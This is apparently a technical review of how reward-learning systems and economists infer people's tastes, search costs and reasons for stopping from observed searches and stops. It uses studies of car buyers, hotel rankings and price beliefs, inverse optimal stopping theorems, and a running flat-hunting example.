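Yavorsky and colleagues used distance to car dealerships in this way. They combined phone location data with registration records for 6,511 people in Texas who had bought a new car from one of five brands. About 91 percent had visited only one dealership, which could mean that search costs were high or that buyers learned little from visits. By comparing how people treated near and distant dealerships, they estimated the spread at 8.16 (95 percent interval about 4 to 17). By this estimate, buyers learned a lot from visits and made few of them because search costs were high.

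Estimating the spread also changed the model's predictions. If one brand brought test drives to customers' homes, its share of the Texas market would rise by 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the brand. With the spread set to 1, the predicted rise was only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

However, the method requires distance to affect only the cost of a visit. Yavorsky and colleagues put that cost at $297 per mile for rural buyers and $446 for urban ones, compared with $45 to $212 in earlier studies. These figures seem too high for the burden of driving a mile. Buyers may also prefer a nearby dealership because they expect to return for servicing, in which case distance affects the value of the purchase too.

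Online shoppers don't have to travel, so researchers often use an option's position on the page, instead of distance, to separate search effort from taste. A hotel further down the list takes more effort to reach, but its position doesn't change the room. Chen and Yao used this method to study 495 people who booked hotels on a travel website after clicking on an average of 2.3 hotels each.

People may expect better options at the top of a list, because many websites put them there. Position would then change their expectations as well as their search costs. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) tested this with 961 people in the United States. In each of ten rounds, participants chose from a list of ten products. Each product had a visible bonus and a hidden one, and participants paid one point for each hidden bonus they revealed.

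One group knew that the products were in random order, so they had no reason to expect more from the top. They still favoured the top products. Moving a product down one place reduced their chance of clicking on it by as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. For another group, the researchers put products with high hidden bonuses near the top without saying so. In that group, moving a product down one place had the same effect as taking off 0.55 points. The groups had behaved alike in the first round, so the difference came from experience.

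Shuffling the list doesn't remove such expectations straight away. In a second study, Fong and colleagues switched from the helpful order to a random one partway through without telling participants, who kept favouring the top for several rounds. A learner that treated this habit as search cost would overestimate both how much people dislike scrolling and how much a website could harm its customers by moving the worst products to the top. A model that ignored expectations predicted that this would reduce consumer surplus (what people gain from their choices after all costs) by 3.3 percent, while one that allowed people to learn predicted 0.84 percent.

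### Repeated searches by the same person

A person who repeatedly buys the same product may like it much more than the alternatives, or only slightly more and not bother to look at the others. Dong, Morozov and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Estimation of Preference Heterogeneity in Markets with Costly Search* with a consumer who prefers product A to product B by 1 on average, though her liking for each varies between occasions. With no search cost, she buys A 76 percent of the time. With a search cost of 0.5 per look, she starts with A and often stops there, so she buys it 91 percent of the time. A learner that ignored search costs would estimate her preference for A at 1.93, almost twice the true amount.

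Records of several searches by the same person help separate these explanations. If she looks at A first every time, she probably has a lasting preference for it. How often she then goes on to look at B indicates how high her search costs are. Dong and colleagues used the searches and purchases of an online retailer's customers, some of whom had shopped in the same product category several times. They found that ignoring search costs would overstate the variation in people's tastes by 30 percent.

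A learner that ignores search costs can also make the opposite error and miss real differences in taste. If everyone slightly prefers the same product, high search costs can lead them all to buy it, even though some prefer it more strongly than others.

This approach assumes that a person's tastes stay the same between searches, which is more plausible for shampoo than for cars or flats that people choose years apart. Dong and colleagues also didn't account for people sticking with a product because switching is a nuisance. Even with repeated searches, the learner can estimate only the ratio of search cost to spread. Yavorsky and colleagues cite a later version of Dong and colleagues' study as evidence that the two are hard to estimate separately.

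### When the record includes what people found

When people search for something the learner can also see, such as a price, the learner can measure its spread directly instead of setting it to 1.

With this kind of data, researchers may be able to infer tastes without knowing why people stopped searching. *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search* (Abaluck and Compiani, 2020) tested such a method in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between three books. They could see each book's title, author, genre, rating and price, but had to incur a cost to see its discount. A standard model that assumed they knew every discount underestimated how much they cared about discounts, because people can't respond to a discount they haven't seen. The new method gave the same results as a version of the experiment in which participants saw all the discounts for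 free.

The method assumes that a shopper who checks one book also checks every book that looked more appealing beforehand. If she checks the book with the biggest discount, she has therefore checked every book that looked better to her. The books she left unchecked looked worse and have smaller discounts, so none can beat it. She ends up with the best book for her, even if she hasn't checked them all.

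The learner doesn't know who these people are, but only they can respond to the size of the biggest discount, so it can infer tastes from how that response changes with the prices and discounts of the other books. This works for people who weigh the cost of each look and for satisficers who start with the most appealing book, but not for someone who stops at the first big enough discount, whatever she thinks of the book. It also wouldn't help with a flat hunter who views flats to find out how they feel, since the letting service doesn't record how they feel to her.

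### Asking people what they expect

A learner can see from recorded prices what a person could have found, but the person may have expected different prices. Jindal and Aribarg (2018), in *The Importance of Price Beliefs in Consumer Search*, asked people what they expected. Their 281 participants imagined buying a KitchenAid mixer from one of 100 sellers. Before searching, they gave the lowest and highest prices they thought possible, then estimated how many sellers would charge less than each of four amounts in between. They answered similar questions after each price they saw, and earned more if their estimates were accurate.

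Most participants did not know the true distribution of prices, although over 80 percent said they were familiar with the average prices of kitchen appliances. Their expectations of the average price varied widely, and most overestimated how much prices differed between sellers.

Jindal and Aribarg then calculated bounds on each person's search cost from when that person stopped searching. The median cost was $7 when they used people's own expectations and $15 when they assumed that everyone knew the true prices. As with McCall's job seekers, this assumption made the estimates too low for optimists, who expected bargains, and too high for pessimists.

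Most of the improvement came from knowing what average price people expected. Replacing their beliefs about the spread of prices with the true spread made little difference. This doesn't conflict with the results for car buyers, because here the researchers knew the true spread and didn't have to set it to an arbitrary value.

The experiment's payments also suggest that the $7 is too low. Participants paid $1 for each look after the first and earned $1 for every $50 they took off the price of the mixer, so a look should have been worth $50 of the mixer's price to them. Jindal and Aribarg suggest that people were freer with the $3 they had received at the start than with money they could earn by finding a lower price. Between 25 and 30 percent of participants also made choices that implied a lower bound on their search cost that was higher than the upper bound. Asking people what they expect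 doesn't help if they don't use those expectations the way the model assumes.

### Expectations that change during a search

A run of poor options can lower a searcher's threshold even if her tastes and search cost stay the same, as when a disappointing viewing sent the flat hunter back to an earlier flat. A learner that assumes her expectations are fixed may overestimate her search cost. If it assumes that her cost is fixed too, it may decide that she likes the flat she takes more than she does. (She may also be finding out what she likes, which would change the values themselves.)

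The mixer experiment provides direct evidence that expectations change in this way. After seeing a price, participants moved their expected average about halfway towards it. Someone who expected $300 and saw $340 would then expect about $320. The higher the price they had come to expect, the more likely they were to stop and buy. In the published version of the study, Jindal and Aribarg (2021) report that people adjusted their expectations less than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, would require. But assuming that people followed the rule caused little error overall in the estimated search costs, if the researchers knew each person's initial expectations.

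In the 2018 analysis, starting expectations also mattered more than later changes to them. Jindal and Aribarg examined the errors that arose from assuming people knew the true prices. They considered how each person's initial beliefs differed from the truth and whether those beliefs rose or fell during the search. The initial beliefs accounted for 89 percent of the variation that these measures explained together. A letting service might therefore avoid much of the error by asking the flat hunter once, before her first viewing, what she expects to find, at least if her search is as short as those in the study, which ended after four prices.

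## Algorithms that recover costs and rewards from many observed stops

Economists usually assume a model such as Weitzman's and estimate the tastes and search costs that best fit a person's searches. They get an estimate even if the person doesn't search that way. A learner can instead use inverse optimal stopping, which takes many of a person's stops and works out which costs and rewards, if any, would have made all of them optimal. Sometimes no costs fit, which shows that the person wasn't optimising in the assumed way. Often a wide range of costs fits, and the learner needs other evidence to choose among them.

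### Comparing a person's own strategies

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) studies someone who gathers evidence about one thing instead of looking through many options. Suppose the flat hunter is trying to tell whether a flat is damp. Each visit costs her 1 and gives her an unreliable clue, such as a musty smell. After any visit she can take the flat, reject it or visit again. She makes a mistake if she takes a damp flat or rejects a dry one.

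The learner's data show whether each flat was damp and whether she took it, but not what clues she noticed or how reliable they were. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy first assume that the data cover enough decisions to determine exactly how often she makes each mistake.

To check that her strategy is optimal, the learner would have to compare it with infinitely many others, and it can't tell how those would have turned out. But it can compare the strategies she used in different environments, where the harm from a mistake differs but the clues and the cost of a visit stay the same. A three-month let and a five-year lease might be two such environments, because she would have to live with a mistake for longer under the lease.

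Suppose half of all flats are damp, and the learner sees this:

| | Three-month let | Five-year lease |
|---|---|---|
| Damp flats that she takes | 30% | 20% |
| Sound flats that she rejects | 30% | 20% |
| Average visits per flat | 2 | 5 |

It can then apply two families of inequalities, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy take from work in economics by Caplin, Dean and Martin.

The "no improving action switches" inequalities require her final action to be the best one given her evidence:

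Σₓ p(x | a) [s(x, a) − s(x, b)] ≤ 0

Here a is the action she chose, b is any alternative, s(x, a) is the cost of choosing a when the truth is x, and p(x | a) is how often x is true when she chooses a. Thirty percent of the flats she takes on short lets are damp. Taking them is right only if 0.3 times the cost of taking a damp flat is at most 0.7 times the cost of rejecting a sound one. The flats she rejects give the same limit in the other direction, so neither mistake can cost more than about 2.3 times as much as the other.

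The "no improving action cycles" inequalities require that she couldn't do better overall by swapping strategies between environments. Suppose for simplicity that both mistakes cost the same, L(short) on a short let and L(long) on a long lease. If the learner knows how many visits she makes on average, it can write:

0.3 L(short) + 2 ≤ 0.2 L(short) + 5

0.2 L(long) + 5 ≤ 0.3 L(long) + 2

A mistake must therefore cost her at most 30 on a short let and at least 30 on a long lease. In the general version of the problem, the learner has no record of how many visits she made. It can add the two inequalities, which cancels the terms for visits, but this shows only that a mistake on a long lease costs at least as much as one on a short let.

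If she had only looked at short lets, the learner would have no other strategy to compare, so any cost per visit would fit. Two environments where mistakes cost the same wouldn't help, because she would behave the same way in both.

The answer is a set of possible costs. A mistake on a short let could cost 5 or 29, and observing more decisions of the same kind would never distinguish the two. Observing her in more environments can narrow the set. If she also looked at one-year lets, made mistakes on 25 percent of them and averaged 3.2 visits, the same comparisons would put the cost of a mistake at no more than 24 on the shortest let, between 24 and 36 on the one-year let, and at least 36 on the longest.

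Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy proved that a person's behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping if some costs satisfy the inequalities, and that the real costs of a person who does stop optimally always satisfy them. But "optimal" here means only that the strategy a person uses in each environment does at least as well there as the strategies she uses in the others would. Suppose a mistake really costs the flat hunter 20 on a short let and 40 on a long lease, but she makes every visit twice and learns nothing from the repeats, so she averages 4 visits for a short let and 10 for a long lease. She still passes the test, and the learner's estimate of what a mistake on a long lease costs her is at least 60.

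### Testing the method on simulated decisions

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried the method on simulated agents that took noisy readings and then decided which source the readings came from. One test had three environments and two kinds of mistake, whose costs, measured in readings, were 2 and 2.5 in the first environment, 4 and 3 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the third. After 100,000 decisions per environment, the true costs were inside the set, as the theorem guarantees. It is harder to tell how narrow the set was, because the plots show the possible costs for each environment with the costs for the other two fixed at their true values.

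A learner that needs a single estimate has to choose one point from the set. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy chose the costs that maximized the total margin by which each strategy beat the others, with a penalty on large costs. They tested this method in 100 environments with four possible sources, drawing each cost at random between 4 and 10. With 10 million decisions per environment, the lowest error was 4.2 percent of the overall size of the true costs. Guessing 7 for every cost would give an error of about 24 percent.

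The 4.2 percent error is a best case. It came from trying penalties of different strengths and measuring the error against the true costs, which a real learner wouldn't have. The simulation also used optimal agents and a billion decisions, far more than any person makes. For smaller samples, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy derived bounds on how often the test would misclassify someone as optimal or non-optimal.

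They suggest that a film website could use the method to learn what people want to watch from which thumbnails they click. But the learner has to know the truth about what the person was trying to find out. A surveyor could say whether a flat was damp. With a film, the person might be trying to find out whether they would enjoy it, and the website can't observe that for films the person skipped.

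### Looking for something until it turns up

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also proved a theorem about searching for a hidden object. The searcher knows how likely the object is to be in each place, how much a look there costs, and how likely a look is to reveal the object if it is there. The best policy is to look next in the place with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. The learner knows where the object was and how many times, on average, the person looked in each place, but doesn't need to know the order of the looks.

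Suppose the flat hunter often loses her keys, which are always in the kitchen or the car. On dry days she looks in the kitchen 1 time and in the car 1.5 times on average. On wet days, when going out to the car is more unpleasant, the averages are 1.4 and 1.2. If a look in the kitchen costs 1 and a look in the car costs c, her dry-day pattern should be the cheaper one on dry days:

1 + 1.5c ≤ 1.4 + 1.2c

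So a look in the car costs her at most 1.33 on dry days and, by the reverse comparison, at least 1.33 on wet days. These figures are relative to the cost of a look in the kitchen, since doubling all the costs would leave her behaviour unchanged. In a simulation with three places and three environments, the true costs again fell inside the set.

In this theorem, the search ends only when the person finds the object. The learner infers costs entirely from where people look, and the stop adds no information because the searcher never decides to stop. The model doesn't fit someone who gives up on the keys and calls a locksmith, or the flat hunter in her main search, where no particular flat is the target and she has to decide when to stop. A learner that left out the searches people gave up on would have an unrepresentative sample, probably one with too many easy searches.

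### Gathering evidence as a single choice

Krishnamurthy (2025) restates these results more simply in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The flat hunter has the same beliefs when she stops visiting whether she updated them after every clue or took in all the clues at once. Her visits are therefore equivalent to a single choice of how accurate her information will be, where greater accuracy costs more. Economists call this kind of choice rational inattention, and the same inequalities apply to it.

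Because of this equivalence, a learner that sees only the truth and the final action can't tell whether she decided after each visit or chose a level of accuracy in advance. Stigler's buyer and McCall's job seeker differ in this way.

The restatement also makes the calculation easier. The earlier inequalities covered every group of environments, and 100 environments form about 10³⁰ groups. Krishnamurthy shows that it is enough to compare environments in pairs, which takes 9,900 comparisons if each pair is compared in both directions. To compare them this way, the learner must also estimate the cost of the evidence in each environment.

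Krishnamurthy warns that the test becomes much less informative when the learner knows neither what the person wants nor what the evidence costs. Someone who doesn't care about the outcome and can search at no cost would satisfy every inequality, whatever they did. To exclude this trivial explanation, he requires each inequality to hold by some minimum margin. The margin keeps the learner from concluding that the flat hunter has no preferences, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is true.

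### Thresholds that move with time

In *An Inverse Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes*, Kruse and Strack (2017) proved a result that makes it difficult for a learner to recognise irrational stopping by an odd pattern of thresholds. They asked which stopping rules someone could make optimal by adding a payment that depends only on when the person stops. In one example, a drug company gradually learns how profitable a new treatment would be. The government wants an earlier launch than the company does but can't see what the company has learned, so it offers a subsidy that depends on the launch date.

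Let X be the company's current estimate of the profit, which moves continuously and at random. Kruse and Strack assume that the higher X is, the less the company expects to gain by waiting a moment longer (or at least that it doesn't expect to gain more). Under this assumption and some technical conditions, a suitable payment exists exactly when the rule is to stop the first time that

X ≥ b(t)

where b(t) is a threshold that can change with time. It may rise, fall or jump, as long as its downward jumps don't add up to an infinite amount. The "only thresholds" half of the result leaves aside cases where the company is indifferent between stopping and waiting. If the payment could depend on X as well as on time, it could make any rule optimal, by cancelling the original payoff and rewarding the company only for stopping where the rule requires.

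The payment stands for whatever the learner can't see that makes one moment a better time to stop than another. A similar calculation works for the flat hunter in a market where offers lapse overnight. Suppose she sees one flat a day for four days and has to take the last if she has turned down the others. If her threshold for tomorrow is b, waiting until tomorrow is worth 50 + b²/200 to her on average, minus the cost of waiting. A flat that only just meets today's threshold should be worth the same to her as waiting.

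| Day | Threshold | Value of waiting, before its cost | Cost of waiting that makes the threshold optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | Takes anything | | |

Her standards drop sharply and then recover. This pattern is optimal if her cost of waiting is 2 on the first night, 38 on the second and 10 on the third, even though it looks erratic. Perhaps the second night's cost is so high because she had to miss a day's work for the third viewing. Almost any other pattern would also be optimal for some set of costs, though some patterns would require her to enjoy waiting.

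Kruse and Strack proved that the payment is unique, apart from a constant added at every date. So if the learner knows how much a person values each outcome, and is right that the person stops optimally, it can infer from a moving threshold how the person's cost of waiting changed. The learner can't confirm either assumption from the threshold, so it would need other evidence, such as the flat hunter's diary, that waiting really was so costly on the second night.

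### What the timing of a stop reveals about patience

People often finish tasks just before a deadline, which can look like procrastination. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) asks whether a learner can infer procrastination if it sees only when people complete a task, such as filing a tax return. Each day the person finds out how worthwhile it would be to do the task that day, and either does it or puts it off. The learner doesn't see these daily values and knows only that they are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

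Heidhues and Strack use a standard model of procrastination in which people discount the future at a steady rate, δ, and discount everything after today by an extra factor, β. Someone with β equal to 1 has no bias towards the present and is time-consistent, so they don't keep planning to do a task tomorrow and then changing their mind. In this model, the chance that someone who hasn't yet done the task will do it rises or stays the same as the deadline approaches.

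They also proved the converse, that any such pattern fits any values of β and δ for some distribution of daily values, as long as the person is fully aware of their bias or completely unaware of it. So timing alone can never show that someone is time-inconsistent, even if the learner knows their long-run discount rate.

For example, suppose two tenants each have two evenings to apply for a rent rebate. On any evening, applying is not worth the trouble with probability one half, slightly worthwhile with probability one quarter, and very worthwhile with probability one quarter.

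| | Patient tenant | Present-biased tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worthwhile evening | 10 | 10 |
| Very worthwhile evening | 50 | 110 |
| Average value of waiting for the second evening | 15 | 30 |
| How that feels on the first evening | 15 | 15 (counts tomorrow at half) |

Both tenants put off applying if the first evening is only slightly worthwhile, but both apply on such an evening if it is their last chance. Each therefore applies with probability 25 percent on the first evening and, if they have not yet applied, 50 percent on the second. An observer could not tell the two apart from any number of records of when they applied.

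A learner could make progress by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of daily values, but its conclusion about patience would then depend on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack show that the learner can narrow down the person's time preferences if it also observes how much the chance to continue is worth to them. A letting service might try to learn this by asking the flat hunter how much she would pay to keep an offer open for another day.

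### Learning when someone stops

Some methods aim for something easier to recover than a person's costs. In *DO-IQS*, Kuchko (2025) tries to recover the stopping region, the set of situations in which someone would stop. Many different rewards can explain the same stops, but the best stopping region for a given problem is unique. Kuchko's method can therefore work with data from one environment, whereas Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's needs at least two. Knowing the stopping region may be enough to predict when the flat hunter will stop, but not to find her a better flat.

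Even the stopping region is difficult to learn because stops are rare in the data. A person who views ten flats and takes the last produces nine decisions to continue and one to stop. Few searches may reach some parts of the boundary between stopping and continuing, which would leave the learner with little evidence of where those parts lie.

Kuchko starts from IQ-Learn, an existing method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and compensates for the shortage of stops in two ways. First, it creates artificial stops similar to the real ones and gives them less weight the less similar they are. This assumes that people make the same decision in similar situations. If the flat hunter took a flat only because her landlord rang, the method would add more misleading stops like that one.

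The other is to keep a running total of what the search has gained or cost so far. Two people looking at the same flat may decide differently if one has already spent much more on the search, and a learner that uses only data about the current flat would miss this. DO-IQS uses recorded data to estimate the running total, the value of each action and how situations change over time.

Kuchko tested the method on 100 simulated paths of a point moving at random in two dimensions, each stopped according to a known optimal rule. DO-IQS was only marginally better than the simpler versions when the stops depended on the current position alone, but noticeably better when they also depended on the running total.

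Kuchko also used records of machine failures, where the task was to intervene before a breakdown. The methods did about as well as or better than an earlier approach based on survival analysis. But on the aircraft-engine data, DO-IQS did so poorly that Kuchko left out its results, and the good results came from simpler versions. Kuchko placed the "expert" stops at or just before the failures. No person had chosen them, so these tests don't show how well the method would learn from people's decisions.

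### Limits on how far people plan

People also search in their heads, and they often act before they have found the best plan. A learner that ignores this may mistake poor planning for a different goal.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who considers possible steps up to a random limit, as if they might give up after considering each new situation. The person then acts on the most promising partial plan and plans again. The learner keeps many guesses about the person's goal and current plan. After each new action, it extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action.

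In one puzzle from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a player has to collect keys and unlock doors to reach one of three coloured gems. The player walks past the door to the red gem and uses a key on a door that leads towards the blue one, without noticing that the blue gem needs two other keys. The player can no longer reach the blue gem, but the learner still infers that it was the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should not treat failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. The same applies to the flat hunter if she hopes for a flat worth 95 and settles for one worth 82.

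The learner's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people who watched ten attempts at the puzzle, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.51 for a standard method that assumes Boltzmann-rational actions. This shows that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that its interpretations are correct. In a separate test on puzzles solved by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time once it had seen three-quarters of the attempt.

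The learner doesn't have to know exactly how persistent the planner is, but large errors reduce its accuracy. In simulations of the gem puzzle, its accuracy at the same point was 73 percent when its assumption about persistence was correct and 53 percent when the planner was much more likely to give up than it assumed. The drop is partly because such a planner behaves more randomly, which makes its behavior harder to interpret even when the learner's assumption is correct.

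Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer a person's planning limit along with their goal. They describe someone who goes to an orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out, even though that route is not any longer. A limit on planning explains this change, but a Boltzmann-rational model can't, because the probability it assigns to each action depends on how good the action is and not on how hard it is to discover.

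Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a program that runs 20 steps has already produced the answers for every smaller number of steps. The learner can therefore compare all the possible limits in about the time it takes to test the largest.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their model on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze. It correctly predicted the next move 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann-rational model. It also recovered how far ahead each agent looked almost perfectly, so they attribute its remaining errors to its estimates of the rewards. These errors remained even though the model assumed the same planning method that the agents used.

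With real people, the gains in prediction were small. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the model was right 84.0 percent of the time when it grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9 percent for the Boltzmann version. When it grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version. In chess, it correctly predicted 44.2 percent of moves, against 43.8 percent for the best alternative.

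The inferred limits were more informative than these scores suggest. Stronger chess players appeared to plan for longer, as did players with more time or stronger opponents. However, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, and learned how good each position was before they estimated the limits, so the chess test didn't involve inferring goals and limits together.

In both planning models, the limit doesn't depend on how promising the plan looks so far, just as Stigler's buyer fixes the number of quotes in advance. Someone who stops thinking because they have found a good enough plan, or because another minute's thought isn't worth the effort, would appear to have a small budget on easy problems and a larger one on hard ones. A learner that treated the budget as a fixed trait would predict that person's behaviour badly when the difficulty changed.

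## Writing a stop into the learner's model of the person

To learn from a stop, a reward-learning system needs a likelihood, a formula for the chance that a person with given tastes would stop at that point.

### A choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general recipe for writing such formulas. The recipe treats any behaviour as a choice, and the learner's designer has to specify the options and what each would have led to. If someone picks one of two videos of a robot, the options are the two videos. If someone says "Avoid the rug", the options are all the instructions they might have given, and the one they gave leads to any route that stays off the rug.

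The probability that the person picks option o is then

P(o) = exp(β R(o)) / Σₖ exp(β R(k))

Here R(o) is the average reward of the outcomes that o might lead to, and the sum covers every option k. In this model, called Boltzmann-rational, the number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as β rises, they come closer to always picking the best option. If β is 1 and one of two options is worth 2 more than the other, the person picks the better one about 88 percent of the time. The learner multiplies its prior belief in each reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

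The recipe can be hard to apply when the set of options is large. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that someone who demonstrates a task may be choosing among infinitely many ways of doing it. A searcher has only two options, stopping or continuing, but the value of continuing is hard to estimate.

### Switching off a robot

Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to a person who switches off a robot partway through a task. The person could have pressed the button or done nothing. Pressing it leaves the robot standing where it is, and doing nothing lets it carry on along its planned route. The probability of pressing it is therefore

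P(off) = exp(β R(halted)) / [exp(β R(halted)) + exp(β R(continued))]

If a person stops a robot that was about to drive over a rug, the learner infers that the person would rather have it stand still than drive over the rug. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this two-way comparison.

Pressing the off button reveals more if the person could have done something else. In one of Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the person could also correct the robot's route, but every correction would have taken it through lava. A learner that took account of the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad. However, the learner's estimates got worse if it assumed that the simulated person had weighed up both kinds of feedback when they had not. Likewise, a user who closes a chat window without pressing "retry" may never have considered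 that button.

### What a searcher compares

Jeon and colleagues don't discuss search, so the analysis that follows extends their recipe and is not their own.

Suppose the letting service has a third flat ready to show when the flat hunter stops and takes the one worth 82. If the learner copies the off-switch formula, it will compare stopping with what would actually have happened next. She would have paid 2 for another viewing and kept the better of the two flats. A learner that assumes she chose correctly will conclude that the third flat is worth less than 84 to her. But she has never seen that flat, so even if it were worth 95 to her, she would have been right to stop, given what she knew.

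A person who halts a robot can often see where it is heading, but a searcher has to compare the best option she has seen with what she expects from looking further. Jeon and colleagues' formula can represent this comparison because it allows an option to lead to a range of possible outcomes. The learner must use the range that the searcher expects, even if it has a more accurate estimate, and must account for the cost of searching when it values looking further.

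Let b be the value of the best option so far, including her outside option, and let c be the cost of the next look. Let W(b) be what she can expect after that look if she makes the best decisions from then on, less the cost of any later looks. The corrected probability of stopping is

P(stop) = exp(βb) / [exp(βb) + exp(β(W(b) − c))]

Without the noise, this is the comparison Koiso and Otani use to describe Weitzman's searcher, who stops when b is larger than W(b) − c. The table shows what the formula predicts for the flat hunter if β is 1, each viewing costs 2, and there are always more flats to see.

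| Best flat so far | Value of searching on, after costs | Chance that she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 80 | Less than one in a million |
| 82 | 81.6 | 59% |
| 95 | 93.1 | 87% |

Looking one step ahead is enough to tell her whether to stop, but not enough for this formula, because the formula also depends on how much better one option is than the other. If she has a flat worth 65, one more viewing would leave her with about 69 on average, after costs. Continuing until she finds a flat worth at least 80 would leave her with 80 on average, after costs.

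W(b) also depends on what she has learned about the market. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) shows that a simple cutoff may not be the best rule when people learn as they search, although it still is under some conditions. The learner may therefore need to calculate W from everything she has seen, not just the best flat.

### Two meanings of satisficing

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula by deriving it from a form of satisficing. They start with a person whose choices fall short of the best option by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. To avoid assuming anything more about the person, they choose the pattern with the most entropy, which leaves the choice as unpredictable as the average allows. That pattern is the Boltzmann formula, and ε determines β. β is high when the shortfall is small, and it is 0 when the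 shortfall is as large as random choice would produce.

They conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann-rationality are equivalent. This is true under their definition of satisficing, which requires choices to be close enough to the best on average. Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that reaches an aspiration level, behaves quite differently.

Suppose the agent always shows flats worth 82, 95 and 70, in that order, to someone who will take the first flat worth at least 80. She takes the 82 every time, which is 13 short of the best. Picking a flat at random would fall short by only 12.7 on average. The Boltzmann formula can match her shortfall only with a β slightly below 0, which would make her a little more likely to choose worse flats and have her take each flat about a third of the time. The formula treats her perfectly predictable choice as almost random because it leaves out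 the order in which she saw the flats.

### Several causes in one formula

The corrected stopping formula has a similar weakness. It allows for only one reason to stop, that searching on isn't worth the cost, and treats everything else as noise. Suppose the flat hunter stops with a flat worth only 55. The formula gives this even a 5 percent chance only if β is as low as 0.12. At that β, it also gives a 44 percent chance that she would pay for another viewing when she already had a flat worth 100. Tiredness may make a person stop too early, but it is no reason to expect her to keep looking after finding a perfect flat.

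The learner can instead give each cause its own chance of ending the search:

P(stop) = Σ P(cause) × P(stop given that cause)

In this example with invented numbers, before observing what a person does, the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 that her decision to stop searching will depend on an aspiration level of 80, 0.3 that it will depend on fatigue, and 0.2 that it will depend on an interruption.

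| Cause | Prior share | Chance of stopping at 80 or above | Chance of stopping below 80 | Share after a stop at 82 | Share after a stop at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Fatigue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Interruption | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

After a stop at 82, the learner multiplies each explanation's prior share by the chance of stopping under that explanation, which gives 0.45, 0.09 and 0.02. It then divides each result by their total, 0.56, to get the new shares. Aspiration is the most likely explanation for a stop at 82, and fatigue for a stop at 55.

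In practice, the learner doesn't know whether the flat is worth 82 or 55 to her, and what it should conclude from her stopping depends on the cause. Suppose it starts with a 20 percent chance that the flat is worth at least 80. If it knows she stopped because of her aspiration level, it should raise that estimate to 82 percent. If it knows she was tired or interrupted, it should leave the estimate at 20 percent, because in this example those causes are equally likely to end a search at a good flat or a bad one. But stopping from fatigue would be some evidence of how tiring she finds viewings. If the learner doesn't know the cause, it should raise the estimate to 51 percent.

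Whatever made her stop, her choice between the flats she has seen is still evidence of which one she prefers.

### What the learner needs to estimate the shares

A real learner would have to estimate the numbers in the table, and a record of stops may not be enough to do that, even if it includes the value of every flat. In the example, she stops at 56 percent of flats worth 80 or more and at 13.5 percent of the others. A model without fatigue predicts the same percentages if aspiration and interruption each have a share of 0.5 and an interruption ends the search 22 percent of the time. The learner can't distinguish fatigue from interruption here because neither depends on how good the flat is.

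To infer why a person stopped searching, the learner needs to observe something that affects one cause of stopping more than the others. For example, the chance of stopping from fatigue might rise with each viewing, while the chance of a call from the landlord stays the same. Without such data, the learner's conclusion will depend on the share it initially assigned to each cause. Krishnamurthy's method reports the whole set of search costs that fit the data, which at least makes this kind of uncertainty visible.

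Knowing which stops are likely to share a cause also helps. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the pieces are independent once the reward is known. Suppose the flat hunter gives up on three online searches in one evening, each time with a best option worth 55. Considered separately, each stop has a 67 percent chance of being due to fatigue. If all three have the same cause, the chance that it was fatigue is 97 percent.

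### Return visits and interruptions

What someone does after stopping can also help reveal why they stopped. Suppose the flat hunter asks the agent to hold the flat worth 82. The chance that she views other flats within a week is 5 percent if she stopped because the flat met her standard, 60 percent if she was tired and 70 percent if something interrupted her. If she does view others that week, the share for fatigue rises from 0.16 to 0.60, and the share for aspiration falls from 0.80 to 0.25. If she doesn't, the share for aspiration rises to 0.91. These chances are invented too, and a real learner would have to estimate them from people whose reasons for stopping it knew.

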